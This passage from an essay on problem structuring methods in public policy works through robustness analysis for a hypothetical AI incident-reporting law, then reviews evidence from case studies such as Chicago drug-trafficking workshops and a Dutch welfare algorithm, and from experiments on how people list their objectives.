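| About related decisions | Will the medicines regulator get its own AI unit under another bill? | Negotiation or joint planning with whoever is deciding |

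Research does little to settle a dispute about values, so people can waste a lot of time if they mistake one kind of uncertainty for another. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, warns that officials making policy on AI in public services may assume they lack only facts, and wait for knowledge that will not resolve their other uncertainties. Friend warns that groups tend to overlook uncertainties about values. His software plots the three kinds of uncertainty on one diagram so that people can see if one is missing.

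The group cannot investigate everything, so for each uncertainty it asks how much the answer would affect the decision and how far anyone could reduce the uncertainty without too much expense or delay. A four-month trial of the capability test would be worthwhile, since half of the acceptable laws use the test. The officials might also wonder how much computation developers will need in ten years, but they could learn little about that from any study they commissioned.

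### Robustness analysis

Friend's software can count how many of the 14 feasible laws include each option. The institute appears in eight and the sector regulator in six. Among the triggers, harm and near misses appear in six each and dangerous capability in only two. Choosing harm or near misses would therefore keep more laws available, but the officials have rejected most of those laws. Friend advises groups to assess how desirable the options are before settling on any, unless some decisions are particularly urgent and the evidence is clear.

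Jonathan Rosenhead, an operational researcher at the London School of Economics, turned a related count into a measure of flexibility. *Robustness in Sequential Investment Decisions* (Gupta and Rosenhead, 1968) is about companies that expand through a series of investments over many years. The plan that looks best at the start may not stay good as conditions change. A company can revise the later parts of its plan, but it may already have built the first factory.

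In Rosenhead (2013), in *Robustness Analysis*, the robustness of a first step is the share of acceptable final options that it leaves available. Let *S* be the set of acceptable options at the planning horizon, the date the plan looks ahead to. Let *Sᵢ* be the part of *S* that is compatible with the first step *dᵢ*, and let *n* stand for the number of options in a set. Then

robustness of *dᵢ* = *n*(*Sᵢ*) / *n*(*S*).

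A step that leaves every acceptable option available scores 1, and a step that leaves none scores 0. For the incident law, *S* contains CPI, CNI, KPI, KNI, KHI and DHS, so the scores are:

| First step | Acceptable laws still available | Robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Institute (I) | CPI, CNI, KPI, KNI, KHI | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Capability test (K) | KPI, KNI, KHI | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| Compute threshold (C) | CPI, CNI | 2/6 = 0.33 |
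| Harm (H) | KHI, DHS | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Dangerous capability (P) | CPI, KPI | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Near miss (N) | CNI, KNI | 2/6 = 0.33 |
| Deployers (D) | DHS | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| Sector regulator (S) | DHS | 1/6 = 0.17 |

The officials can name the institute now and still have five acceptable laws to choose from. If they had started with who has to report, the question newspapers ask most often, even the best answer would have ruled out half of the acceptable laws.

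The group can recalculate the scores after each step. Once the group has chosen the institute, the capability test would keep three of the remaining five laws (0.60) and the compute threshold would keep two (0.40).

These scores assume that the same six laws will be acceptable whatever happens. *Robustness and Optimality as Criteria for Decisions*, a comment from 1973, covers the more general case, in which performance depends on both the sequence of decisions and the future environment. IfM's *Robustness Analysis*, a short guide from Cambridge University's Institute for Manufacturing, notes that the method also works with several futures. If training became so cheap that small companies could build dangerous models without reaching the compute threshold, CPI and CNI would no longer be acceptable, leaving KPI, KNI, KHI and DHS. The institute and the capability test would then score 3/4, and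 the compute threshold would score 0. The institute therefore does well in both futures. The compute threshold depends heavily on training remaining expensive, so the officials have good reason to leave it out of the bill until they know more.

### The final package

A strategic choice workshop ends with what Friend calls a progress package. It separates what the group will do now from what it will leave until later, and it covers both decisions and uncertainties. The officials' package might look like this:

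| | Decisions | Uncertainties |
|---|---|---|
| **Now** | **Action:** The bill names the institute as the body that receives reports, and gives it €5 million for staff and secure storage. | **Inquiries:** The institute tries out the capability test on ten models, three of them small (four months). The minister asks a parliamentary committee whether companies should have to report near misses (two months). The ministry works out with sector regulators how to share reports (three months). |
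| **Later** | **Deferred choices:** Ministers decide who reports in month 6, after the trial. They decide what triggers a report in month 8. | **Contingency plans:** If the capability test is unreliable, ministers use the compute threshold. If most serious harm comes from ordinary uses, they switch to reports from deployers to sector regulators. If a disaster happens before month 6, they order developers above the threshold to report for the time being. |

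The package lets ministers present the bill on time without pretending to know everything it should contain. It also gives each open question an owner and a date, because deferred questions could otherwise easily go undecided.

Choosing the institute rules out only one acceptable law, DHS, which is why the plan to switch to deployers and sector regulators matters. The bill would need to let ministers make this switch. Otherwise, they would have to ask parliament for a new law after discovering that they had chosen the wrong body.

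Friend allows a group to adopt a package as a commitment, as a recommendation to someone else, or as one strategic option among several. The officials can only recommend theirs, because the cabinet makes the final decision. If the cabinet accepts the institute but refuses to pay for the trial, the officials should return to their scores before month 6.

### What the score leaves out

A robustness score is less objective than it looks, because it depends on which laws someone counts as acceptable. The six acceptable laws reflect what the officials think the law is for. A civil-rights lawyer might care most about people who lose a loan or a hospital appointment because of a faulty model, and might accept only laws that send reports of harm to a sector regulator, which can order a bank or hospital to put things right. Her acceptable laws would be CHS, KHS and DHS. On her list, the sector regulator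 scores 3/3 and the institute scores 0.

DHS is the only law on both lists, but the officials' most robust first step rules it out. The group cannot detect this conflict with Rosenhead's formula if the lawyer is absent when it decides what is acceptable. A facilitator could calculate the scores separately for each party and treat a large difference as a sign that the parties are still trying to solve different problems.

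The formula also counts every acceptable law equally, so the scores depend on how finely the group divides its options. Suppose an official replaces "sector regulator" with three equally suitable regulators, for medicines, banking and transport. DHS becomes three laws, and the total rises from six to eight. Without anyone learning anything new about AI, the institute's score falls from 0.83 to 0.63, and the score for deployers rises from 0.17 to 0.38, the same as the capability test's.

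Some end states are also much more likely to be needed than others. If the officials thought DHS had a 50% chance of turning out to be the best law, and each of the other five had a 10% chance, they could add up the chances instead of counting the laws. The institute and the sector regulator would then both score 0.50. This would be a better measure if anyone knew the chances. Rosenhead's method is meant for people who do not, and for them invented probabilities might be worse than equal weights. But if everyone involved thinks one outcome is far more likely than the rest, it would be odd to ignore this.

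Another assumption is that later decision-makers will choose well. After choosing the institute, a future minister could still pick any of eight feasible laws, including three the officials rejected (CHI, DHI and DNI). Dangerous capability scores only 0.33, but the bars leave just two laws that use it, CPI and KPI, and both are acceptable. If the officials expect a careless or hostile successor, they may prefer this less flexible step because it leaves that person no unacceptable law to choose. This is similar to the case for deliberate lock-in.

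Keeping options open takes money and time. To remain ready for all five laws, the institute needs biologists who can assess a dangerous capability and investigators who can examine an accident. Meanwhile, developers do not know which records to keep, and for at least six months nobody has a duty to report anything. If it cost €2 million a year to stay ready for KHI, and hardly anybody expected to choose it, the officials should probably give it up. The formula would count this as a loss of flexibility and ignore the saving. *A rigorous definition of Robustness Analysis* (Wong and Rosenhead, 2000) revised the definition and constructed new robustness scores, but a government cannot work out from a count of outcomes how much to pay for flexibility.

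More fundamentally, the officials can only count laws they have thought of. Nordström argues that decisions about AI in public services involve uncertainty about what is possible, as well as which known possibility will come true. In two years, most incidents might involve groups of AI agents from different companies, and no single developer or deployer would know what went wrong. None of the 18 laws would handle such incidents well. The institute might still be a good first step because its staff could study the new problem, but its score of 0.83 doesn't reflect that.

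These weaknesses make the exact scores unreliable, but the method can still be useful. The officials' table shows that they can choose who receives reports before they choose who sends them, which they might not have noticed in an ordinary meeting. They should check whether this conclusion still holds after a few reasonable changes to the list of acceptable laws. It holds if training becomes cheap but not if the lawyer's objections are right, so they should talk to her before they spend the €5 million.

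### Robust decision making

Robust decision making has a similar name but a different purpose. Analysts test complete strategies in a wide range of plausible futures, often with a computer model, and look for one that performs reasonably well in most of those futures compared with the alternatives. They do not need to agree on how likely each future is.

Suppose the officials estimate what share of serious incidents would reach someone able to act on them under three of their acceptable laws. For each future, they measure how far each law falls short of the best of the three. The invented results might be:

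| Law | A few large developers dominate | Training becomes cheap | Ordinary uses cause most harm | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPI | 90% | 30% | 20% | 65 points |
| KNI | 80% | 70% | 40% | 45 points |
| DHS | 30% | 40% | 85% | 60 points |

KNI has the smallest worst shortfall, although it is the best law in only one of the three futures. It does badly when banks and hospitals cause most of the harm, so an analyst would then try to improve it for that case. The officials might add a duty for deployers to tell developers about accidents, then run the comparison again.

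This uses more information than robustness analysis, under which all three laws would count as acceptable. But it requires someone to estimate how each law would perform in each future, and nobody has a dependable model of AI incidents that could produce these numbers. The parties must also agree on what to measure. The lawyer, for example, might object that a report has done little good if the person refused a loan never hears about it.

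The officials could combine the two methods, using rough estimates like these to decide which laws are acceptable and then Rosenhead's ratio to decide which part of the law to settle first. In this example the methods agree, because KNI is still available after the government chooses the institute.

### Sunset and review clauses

A legislature can also keep its options open by setting a date for a law to expire or be reviewed. A sunset clause ends the law on that date unless the legislature renews it. A review clause requires someone to examine the law by that date, but the law stays in force if nobody acts on the findings. The difference matters most when a legislature is busy or divided, because supporters need a majority to keep a law that has a sunset clause, while critics need one to change a law that has only a review clause.

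Nordström discusses three ways of spreading a decision over time, taken from the philosopher Gertrude Hirsch Hadorn. Decision-makers can postpone the decision, make a provisional decision and reconsider it later, or plan a series of linked decisions. As an example of postponement, the European Parliament asked the European Commission in 2021 to consider a moratorium on public authorities' use of facial recognition in public spaces until the technical standards fully respected fundamental rights. Nordström does not recommend relying on postponement alone, because much of the uncertainty about AI would remain afterwards. Sunset and review clauses make a decision provisional, and the officials' package is a series of linked decisions.

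With a sunset clause, the officials could require reports from developers above the compute threshold now and let this duty expire after two years. The threshold scored only 0.33 because choosing it ruled out four of the six acceptable laws. If the duty really did expire, all six would be available again and the score would be 1. Any other first step with the same clause would also score 1, so the formula would no longer help the officials choose between them.

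Lock-in would make the threshold hard, but not impossible, to change, because developers would have built their reporting systems around it. The officials should therefore ask how hard it would be to switch from the threshold to each of the other acceptable laws, as well as whether they could.

People also have less reason to take a temporary duty seriously. A developer may put off building a proper reporting system if the law might lapse before the system is finished. Nordström warns that leaving a decision open for reconsideration can weaken commitment to carrying it out, and recommends setting the criteria for revision in advance. The bill could, for example, require ministers to replace the compute threshold if models below it cause more than a fifth of serious incidents in the first 18 months.

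This criterion is clear, but the law would not produce the evidence needed to apply it. Developers below the threshold would have no duty to report, so the institute's records would contain few incidents involving their models, however many occurred. The reviewers might conclude from this that the threshold was working well. To avoid this, the bill would have to fund another source of evidence from the start, such as a regular survey of hospitals and banks about accidents with models of any size.

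## The record of these methods in public policy

Suppose a health ministry holds a problem structuring workshop about long waits in emergency departments. The officials arrive thinking hospitals need more doctors. A ward manager explains that forty of her beds hold patients who are well enough to leave but have nobody to look after them at home, so patients in the emergency department cannot move to her ward. The group agrees that the main problem is a shortage of home care. The ministry pays for more of it, and a year later the waits are shorter.

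This workshop produced a better problem definition, an agreement, a decision and a better outcome. Any of these can happen without the others. The group might agree about home care, for example, and then find that the finance ministry refuses to pay. Each measure of success also needs its own evidence:

| Measure | Possible evidence | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Better problem definition | Outside experts compare definitions from before and after the workshop | The experts may share the group's blind spots |
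| Agreement | Participants state their views before and after | The group may agree on the wrong problem |
| Decision adopted | A law, a budget or a contract | Ministers may have planned it anyway |
| Better outcome | Shorter waits | A mild winter also shortens waits |

Agreement is the easiest of the four to study because researchers can give participants a questionnaire before they go home. Outcomes are the hardest because they may take years to appear and have many other causes.

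### Why most of the evidence comes from single cases

*Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods* (Midgley, Cavana and colleagues, 2013) found that researchers often make large claims for these methods but usually support them with a single case. Most justifications rest on the researchers' own reflections. Midgley and colleagues do not dismiss these reflections, since many of the researchers are very experienced, but they warn that people may miss evidence that does not fit their idea of what matters. Researchers who go beyond their own reflections mostly interview participants or survey them afterwards. Very few compare different methods, or cases run by different people.

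The largest comparison that Midgley and colleagues discuss is a 2002 study by Beierle and Cayford, who assessed 239 cases of public participation on a standard set of variables. Intensive processes, such as mediation workshops, did better than less intensive ones, such as public meetings, on a wide range of outcomes. Problem structuring is also fairly intensive, so Midgley and colleagues are cautiously optimistic about it. But Beierle and Cayford did not treat problem structuring as a separate category, so their results are only indirect evidence about it. Intensity also may not have caused the better results. An agency may choose mediation when the parties are already willing to bargain, and hold a public meeting when the law requires one and nobody expects to change their mind.

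Midgley and colleagues doubt that a bigger study could settle which methods work everywhere. They argue that knowledge about a method always depends on somebody's purposes, values and boundary judgements. Practitioners keep inventing and revising methods, so a fixed list of variables may not stay relevant. And a particular agency could not learn from a general verdict what will help with its problem. They also cite objections to field experiments with control groups. One critic thinks such controls are unethical when a real community has a problem, and others point out that it is hard to find two situations similar enough to compare.

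These arguments are stronger against a single final ranking of methods than against comparison in general. Patients differ too, but medical researchers assign many of them to treatments at random so that the differences roughly cancel out. A government trying to reduce hospital waits could randomly assign twenty regions to a structuring workshop and another twenty to their usual planning meeting, then ask outsiders to judge the resulting plans without knowing which method produced each one.

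Midgley and colleagues propose that evaluators look at four things together. In the hospital example, they might ask:

- **Context:** Do the hospitals and home-care agencies trust each other enough to share figures?
- **Purposes:** Does the minister want to find the cause of the waits, or only to be seen consulting people?
- **Methods:** What does the method assume about the problem, and how skilfully did this facilitator use it?
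- **Outcomes:** What changed, for whom, and did anyone expect it?

The researcher is part of all four. For example, a university researcher may choose a method because she wants to publish a paper about it, and the participants may trust her less if they notice.

The framework comes with a questionnaire for the end of a workshop. Fourteen of its questions cover what the workshop may have achieved, and thirteen cover what can go wrong. These questions stay the same across projects so that researchers could eventually compare methods, while other sections change to suit local needs. Midgley and colleagues acknowledge that the questionnaire cannot capture long-term outcomes. It is also unlikely to detect an error of the third kind, because a group that has confidently chosen the wrong problem may still give its workshop high marks.

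Later reviewers have asked for stronger evidence. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2015), in *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building*, reviewed a related practice in which participants build a causal model together, often as a step towards a computer simulation. They want researchers to study several cases at a time, work more in applied settings than in controlled ones, and add more objective measures to their surveys.

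*Dealing with complexity* (Kogetsidis, 2025) reviewed practical applications of problem structuring methods published over 15 years. It found that the main methods have stayed popular and that practitioners often combine newer ones with traditional operations research. The methods are well established in Europe but still less recognized in the United States. The review is useful evidence of how much people use the methods but weak evidence that they work, because consultants are less likely to write articles about workshops that went badly.

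### Organised drug crime in Chicago

Sydelko and colleagues documented their work on drug trafficking in Chicago in unusual detail. The work was Pamela Sydelko's doctoral project, and no government body had authorized it to set up anything. The participants, who had an average of 15 years' experience, each volunteered about 30 hours. They came from the Chicago police, the FBI, the Drug Enforcement Administration, the Coast Guard, the customs service and the Departments of Defense and the Treasury.

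The researchers first met 13 people individually, for about 90 minutes each. Each person wrote parts of the problem on cards, such as cartels, growers and street gangs, linked them with sticky notes, and rated most of them from 1 to 5 by importance. Working alone let junior staff express their views before senior colleagues could intimidate them. It also made people notice how much of the problem they knew little about. The researchers then merged the maps with software.

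Five people from five agencies spent a day correcting the merged map. A local official had rated one element 5, and an official with a national and international role had rated it 1. The local official began to give way, but the facilitator and others asked him to explain his rating, and after a long discussion the two agreed on 3. The group also found that one member thought local gangs were employees of the cartels, while another thought they were contractors. The difference could matter a great deal to the police. Gangs that are contractors, for instance, may find another customer when a cartel collapses.

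The group noticed gaps in its knowledge and suggested more agencies, so the researchers recruited four more people. Three of them joined three of the original group for a second workshop, in which they could afford only five imaginary interventions. They chose these:

1. Share intelligence better between agencies.
2. Find and remove the intermediaries who connect international organisations with local gangs.
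3. Give more local officers security clearance.
4. Put more effort into stopping money laundering.
5. Make use of gangs' communications on social media.

Nine of the 13 participants answered a questionnaire about the individual sessions, and eight of them gave the top mark, "very useful". Everyone at the second workshop gave it the top mark too. They reported that they understood the other agencies better and had started to trust them. The method worked less well for at least one participant, who remained unwilling to disagree with the others even when the facilitator asked directly.

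The participants then wanted to know how their agencies could act on what they had learned. In *Designing interagency responses to wicked problems*, Sydelko, Espinosa and Midgley (2024) describe using a board game to design an organisation called BlueNet. The game is based on the viable system model, which sets out the functions an organisation needs to survive, such as coordinating daily work and watching for future threats. BlueNet would let the agencies work together without putting one of them in charge. The participants worried about its staff costs, whether agencies would keep control of their budgets, and whether the process would still work with their chief executives present.

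The researchers did not intend to change American policy. Their evidence of a later effect is a message from one participant, who wrote several months afterwards that the method was "still influencing us heavily". *Collaborative Learning and Coordination Across Agency Boundaries to Tackle Wicked Problems*, Sydelko's thesis (2022), concludes that the approach shows significant promise for other problems. That is a reasonable hope after one trial, but only the volunteers and the people who had designed the method evaluated it.

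The project provides good evidence that officials from rival agencies can agree on a shared map. It is less clear whether they identified the right problem. All five of their priorities concern policing, intelligence or money laundering. Sydelko and colleagues point out that some people see drugs mainly as a public health problem and want to limit access to prescription opioids, which can lead users to heroin. The researchers tried and failed to recruit health departments. They also left out drug users and dealers, because they expected officials not to speak openly in front of criminals. A doctor might have argued for spending part of the imaginary budget on treatment, which could reduce what every cartel earns.

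### Planning in Teesside, and the missing failures

The strategic choice approach has a longer history in government. Hobbs cites one of its first uses, in Teesside, an industrial area of north-east England, where researchers and local partners treated the project as a chance to learn from each other. A local authority planner who took part valued the approach because it accepts that the future is uncertain and favours flexible decisions. The planner's opinion is about how the group made decisions, so it doesn't show whether housing or roads in Teesside improved.

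Sydelko and colleagues list fifteen earlier projects that applied the viable system model to problems involving several organisations, including a national programme against poverty, communication after disasters, and housing for older people. Checkland and a colleague used soft systems methodology to redesign contracting in Britain's National Health Service. These examples show that officials in many fields have been willing to try these methods, but we cannot calculate a success rate from them because nobody keeps a matching list of projects that officials abandoned.

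Researchers know some of the reasons these methods fail. Drawing on other studies, Midgley and colleagues report that projects can fail when key decision-makers are not committed, managers withhold information, participants lack the necessary skills, or practical obstacles stop anyone from carrying out the ideas. Hidden agendas can also lead people to sabotage a project. The same researcher can therefore succeed with a method in one project and fail with it in another.

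A government can also ignore a method. One reader of Hobbs's article, who had attended a training session with Friend, suspected that British politicians would find the strategic choice approach too threatening to welcome it. Hobbs agreed that this was possible and noted that Friend had carried out many of his projects abroad. The reader did not explain the threat, but the progress package may be part of it, because a minister who publishes postponed choices and unresolved disagreements gives the opposition things to attack. Hobbs is more hopeful about officials. In 2020 she took part in a short project with the Cabinet Office, which was developing a strategy to make systems thinking part of civil service culture.

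### A welfare system in a Dutch city

One recent project applied these methods to a case closer to AI. Several Dutch cities publish registers of the algorithms they use so that citizens can hold the cities to account. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) studies one entry in such a register: Avola, a program that applies the written rules on welfare benefits and advises caseworkers on whether someone is eligible. Avola does not learn from data, so the case is more about automated decisions in general than about modern AI.

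Eight people took part in the project: four from the city, two from the municipal ombudsman's office, which mediates between citizens and the city, and two from civil society organisations. Six of them attended three-hour mapping workshops, one for city staff and one for outsiders. The researchers had drawn a first map of Avola from the register and other documents. Participants received a large printed copy and eleven questions, worked alone for 40 minutes, and then compared notes and kept adding to their maps. The researchers combined the six maps into one.

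The groups added different things to the map. The civil society staff added ways to complain outside the city administration, such as the courts and the data protection authority, and asked who had carried out the city's risk assessments. The city's staff added the politicians who had commissioned Avola and had to approve it. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One of them said that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The other said that their work was about the human interest, and that thinking in systems was completely different.

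The method partly failed here. The ombudsman's staff are more interested in how a decision affects a citizen than in how the system works. A diagram of committees and complaint procedures doesn't show that someone who loses her benefits may have to choose between rent and food. A facilitator could have started from one citizen's case and asked what had gone wrong at each step.

de Troya and colleagues then used a technique from safety engineering to work out how the controls around Avola might fail. In one scenario, a database holds out-of-date information about a citizen. Avola recommends refusing benefits, and the caseworker accepts this because the program seems only to apply the law. The citizen complains, but the city may handle each complaint separately, so nobody notices that the same error keeps recurring. The city's own assessment of Avola gave no error rate. It described errors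 as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

The researchers conclude that they could not have found these hazards from the register alone. This is probably true, but the register was easy to improve on because it contained very little. Some of the most important facts, including the missing error rate, came from the city's internal assessment, which a careful auditor could have read without holding a workshop. The scenarios are also hypothetical. The researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's rights, and they report no change to Avola or to the register.

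Welfare applicants did not take part, although Roel Dobbe, one of the researchers, had argued in 2021 that the people an AI system affects should help set its criteria. Staff from the ombudsman's office and civil society organizations spoke for the applicants. The program's developers did not take part either, nor did any caseworker who might have explained how often colleagues overrule the program.

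### Workshops on AI policy

Researchers have also held a few workshops on AI policy. None has had a documented effect on law or government policy, and most differ from problem structuring in an important way.

In the summer of 2022, AI experts from business, universities and civil society in Hungary tried backcasting, in which people describe an ideal future and work backwards to the steps that would lead there. In two one-day workshops, the panel agreed on a vision, set goals for 2060, and proposed steps for 2025, 2040 and 2050. The researchers then mapped how the goals and other factors affected each other, and individual well-being had the most arrows pointing to it. The panel also wanted AI to be open source, stay under human oversight and respect the planet's ecological limits.

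Backcasting can free people from assuming that present trends must continue. But it is easier to agree on well-being in 2060 than on who should pay for it next year. The panel was also not very diverse, with only one woman. It never discussed European regulation, although the EU was negotiating its AI Act at the time. A member of parliament voting on the Act would have learned what these experts hoped for, but not which amendments to support.

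*The wicked problem of AI policy design* describes a toolkit that its developers tried with 23 technology researchers and practitioners. The participants examined existing uses of AI to find points for policymakers to consider, listed current and likely uses in their own fields, and worked together on proposals for policy interventions. *AI Policy Design & Evaluation Digital Toolkit* (Khan and Saarim, 2025) describes a set of cards for similar work. One suite shows uses of AI, another shows government tools such as information, legal authority and money, and a third lists points to consider in an evaluation. Users also map the problem to look for contradictions and unintended consequences.

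Starting from particular uses is sensible because people can discuss "a hospital uses AI to sort X-rays" more precisely than "AI in medicine". The trial produced a catalogue and some proposals, and its developers value it mainly for finding blind spots and helping more people join the debate. However, Khan and Saarim intend their cards for policymakers, and technologists may not be good substitutes. Officials have to consider whether a proposal would survive a court challenge or a budget cut, so they may reject one that engineers spent hours designing.

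Companies can hold such workshops too. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) reports on a 90-minute workshop in November 2025 for seven engineers and developers and one product owner. The first author presented 14 requirements that followed from the EU's AI Act. Small groups worked out strategies for meeting them, and everyone placed the strategies on a chart of impact against effort. Staff who know a company's daily work can probably tell which strategies are practical. But the 14 requirements were fixed beforehand, so this was problem-solving in Liu and Maas's sense, and participants had little opportunity to pursue dangers outside the requirements, even ones they considered worse.

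*Interactive AI and Human Behavior* (2025) describes a workshop that came closer to problem-finding. University researchers met with people from think tanks, civil society and companies to discuss AI systems that people form relationships with. They used scenarios from healthcare, finance and education to look for problems that more conventional AI does not cause. For example, a patient might stop telling her doctor about her symptoms because she prefers to tell a chatbot.

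### Mapping and ranking the risks of AI

Morphological analysis is another way to set out a complicated problem. Analysts list its dimensions, list the possible conditions of each, and rule out pairs of conditions that cannot occur together, much as the strategic choice approach does with option bars. Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, applied it to the future of AI. They used 14 dimensions, such as who develops advanced AI, how quickly its abilities grow and how strongly governments regulate it. By their count, these had 47 conditions. Four of the dimensions had four conditions each and the other ten had three, which gives 4⁴ × 3¹⁰, or 15,116,544, possible futures. (This adds up to 46 conditions, so their count appears to be one too high.)

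A small group of experts normally works through a morphological analysis together. Kilian and colleagues used a survey instead because they thought knowledge about advanced AI was too limited and disputed for the usual approach. They received 42 sets of ratings for the impact of each condition and 79 for its likelihood. They averaged the ratings for each pair of conditions and used software to group similar pairs into scenarios. A sudden jump in AI's abilities received the highest impact score, 88 out of 100, but scored only 45 for likelihood.

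The survey reached far more people than a workshop could have, including staff at leading AI companies. It also showed that beginners' ratings varied much more than those of experienced respondents. But it did not keep disagreements visible, which is central to problem structuring. If one expert rates the impact of an arms race at 20 and another at 100, the average is 60, the same as if both had chosen 60. A facilitator would ask the two experts what each was imagining.

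The respondents also had no chance to change the model. When some were concerned that the conditions overlapped, Kilian and colleagues told them to rate each one independently. In a workshop, they could have redrawn the categories. The averages are also dated, since the respondents thought that general AI would most likely arrive in 20 to 40 years, whereas many forecasters now expect it within a few years. The scenarios may still help analysts imagine different futures, but a government would have to do more work before it could base a decision on them.

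*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a much larger exercise, a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after learning what the others think. Of the 272 experts who took part, 214 completed all three rounds. For each risk, the experts estimated how likely different levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, were over five years in two scenarios.

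A ranking like this would help a government that has accepted a list of risks and needs to divide its budget among them. It would help less if people disagreed about the list. The three advisers described at the start could each find the risk that worries them most and argue about its position, but they would not learn from the ranking that a law against one risk could make another worse.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) came out of a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. The workshop dealt more directly with an ill-defined problem, since laws and international commitments recommend that developers of frontier models assess the risks to society but mostly leave the method undefined. The paper identifies gaps in research and practice that hinder the development of good methods.

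The paper also makes a boundary judgement by considering whole AI systems, including the tools and interfaces that people connect to a model, rather than the model alone. A model that can only answer questions might pass a safety assessment, but a company could connect it to software that orders laboratory supplies. If a law covered only the model, nobody would have to assess the combination. A law covering the whole system would require that assessment, but someone would have to decide whether the developer or the company was responsible for it.

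## What controlled experiments show

Case studies rarely show whether a workshop succeeded because of its method, its facilitator or its participants' goodwill. Experimenters can separate these causes by giving the method to only some people. Hardly anyone has done this with a complete problem structuring method, but psychologists and management researchers have tested three common workshop activities: stating objectives, drawing causal maps and arguing against a plan.

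### Stating objectives

Facilitators depend on participants to say what they want from a decision. Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, tested how well people can do this. Participants wrote down every objective that mattered to them in a particular decision. They then ticked the relevant objectives on a master list of about thirty and marked which of these matched something they had already written. Ticked objectives without a match counted as missed.

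| | Full-time MBA students | Executive MBA students | MBA students seeking internships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable sample | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Decision | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a business school (already made) | Choosing a summer internship (still open) |
| Time to write the list | Part of a 15-minute session | Part of a class exercise | One week, with a reminder |
| Relevant objectives | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
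| Already on their own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Missed | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

The paper's abstract says that participants omitted "nearly half" of their objectives, but these averages come to slightly more than half.

Many of the missed objectives were important. The full-time students ranked their objectives straight after the matching, so they may have favoured the ones they had remembered to write down. Even so, 71% had missed at least one of their own top five. The executive students ranked theirs about a week later, when they were less likely to recall which objectives they had written. Of these, 79% had missed one of their top five, and 35% had missed the most important one. The internship students rated each objective from 1 to 9, giving an average of 7.4 to the objectives they had written and 6.8 to those they had missed.

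Laziness does not explain the missed objectives well. Among the full-time students, those who wrote shorter lists did not miss more objectives. The internship students had a week to think, could consult other people, and were making a decision that would affect their careers. Participants were also generous in matching the lists, and one counted "has a multicultural and multidisciplinary group of coworkers" as a match for meeting senior managers.

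Suggestion is harder to rule out, because a student who had never thought about leadership skills may tick them simply because they sound sensible. When the researchers asked the internship students to rate an invented objective, mentoring other employees, it scored only 2.9. The students therefore did not rate everything highly, but the invented objective was not on the list from which they had ticked their own, so they may still have ticked some objectives that had not mattered to them before. Some items also overlapped, such as "enhances my resume" and "improves my attractiveness for full-time job offers". A student who wrote one of these and forgot to match it to both would seem to have missed an objective. The exact share is therefore uncertain, but these problems seem unlikely to explain why a third of the executive students missed their own top objective.

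Keeney had seen something similar at Seagate, a disc drive maker that bought about a dozen software firms in the 1990s and had to combine them into one company. He interviewed 12 executives for about an hour each, prompted them with categories such as customers, shareholders and society, and sent each a written list to correct. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but the average executive named 14 and only one named more than half. Only one gave an objective for society. The executives later agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted. Their agreement is weaker evidence than the ticked lists, because Seagate's chairman was one of the 12 and the others had reasons to agree.

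Bond and colleagues had no direct evidence that missing an objective leads to a worse decision. For example, a student who forgets to list "pleasant colleagues" may still notice at the interview that the staff seem unhappy.

### Getting people to list more

In a follow-up paper, *Improving the Generation of Decision Objectives*, Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010) looked for the causes of overlooked objectives and for remedies. They asked students who had listed their objectives for buying a poster why they had missed so many. About half of the 78 usable answers blamed thinking too narrowly, and about a third blamed not thinking enough. The 2008 data also showed narrow thinking. When the researchers sorted the full-time students' objectives into four categories, students had written an average of 2.6 objectives from their best-covered category and 0.6 from their worst. If the categories had made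 no difference, these averages would have been about 1.8 and 1.4.

In one experiment, 158 MBA students each filled in a page that was blank, had five category headings, or began with four examples. Students given the headings wrote more objectives than those given the blank page (12.7 against 9.2), but both groups missed an average of 7.9 objectives that they recognized on a master list they saw afterwards. The headings made their objectives more specific but did not make their lists more complete. Students given the examples missed 10.8, perhaps because the examples drew their attention away from other objectives.

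A second attempt worked better. The researchers had 295 students list their objectives for an internship, then randomly assigned each student one of six requests to add more. The lists averaged 6.4 objectives before the request.

| Request | Average number added | Share who added any |
|---|---|---|
| Review your list and add anything you missed | 0.55 | 20% |
| People usually miss more than half; add any others | 2.77 | 88% |
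| The same message; add at least three | 3.08 | 87% |
| The same message; add at least six | 3.90 | 94% |
| The same message; add at least nine | 4.87 | 87% |
| The same message; add any others under four headings | 3.56 | 81% |

Simply asking people to check their lists had very little effect. Telling them that they had probably missed a lot increased the number of items they added fivefold, and giving them an ambitious target increased it further.

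Students rated the added objectives almost as important as the original ones (7.23 against 7.28). But most of them had read in the message that the objectives people miss are "just as important", which may have influenced their ratings. Some students who were asked for nine more objectives may also have padded their lists, which would inflate the counts in the table.

Bond and colleagues recommend that public agencies ask each stakeholder for a list of objectives before any group discussion, because people who hear others' ideas may stop pursuing their own. The agency should then combine the lists and show each stakeholder where its objectives appear. A regulator could do this cheaply. But the students in these experiments had forgotten their own objectives, and asking the same people to try again will not recover the objectives of stakeholders the regulator never asked.

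Bond and colleagues thought a master list would seldom exist for an individual decision, but a language model can now draft one in seconds. The experiment with examples suggests that people should write their own lists before reading the model's. Since the experiments predate such models, they do not show whether a generated list would remind people of what they already want or lead them to want what the model suggests.

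### Causal maps

Supporters of causal mapping expect it to help a group combine what its members separately know. Experimenters can test this with a "hidden profile", a task in which the group finds the best option only if its members pool their information. Suppose three officials must choose between two laboratories for testing frontier models. All three know about two advantages of laboratory A. Laboratory B has three equally important advantages, but each official knows about only one of them. Deciding alone, each official would choose A, and the group will choose A too unless they share what they know.

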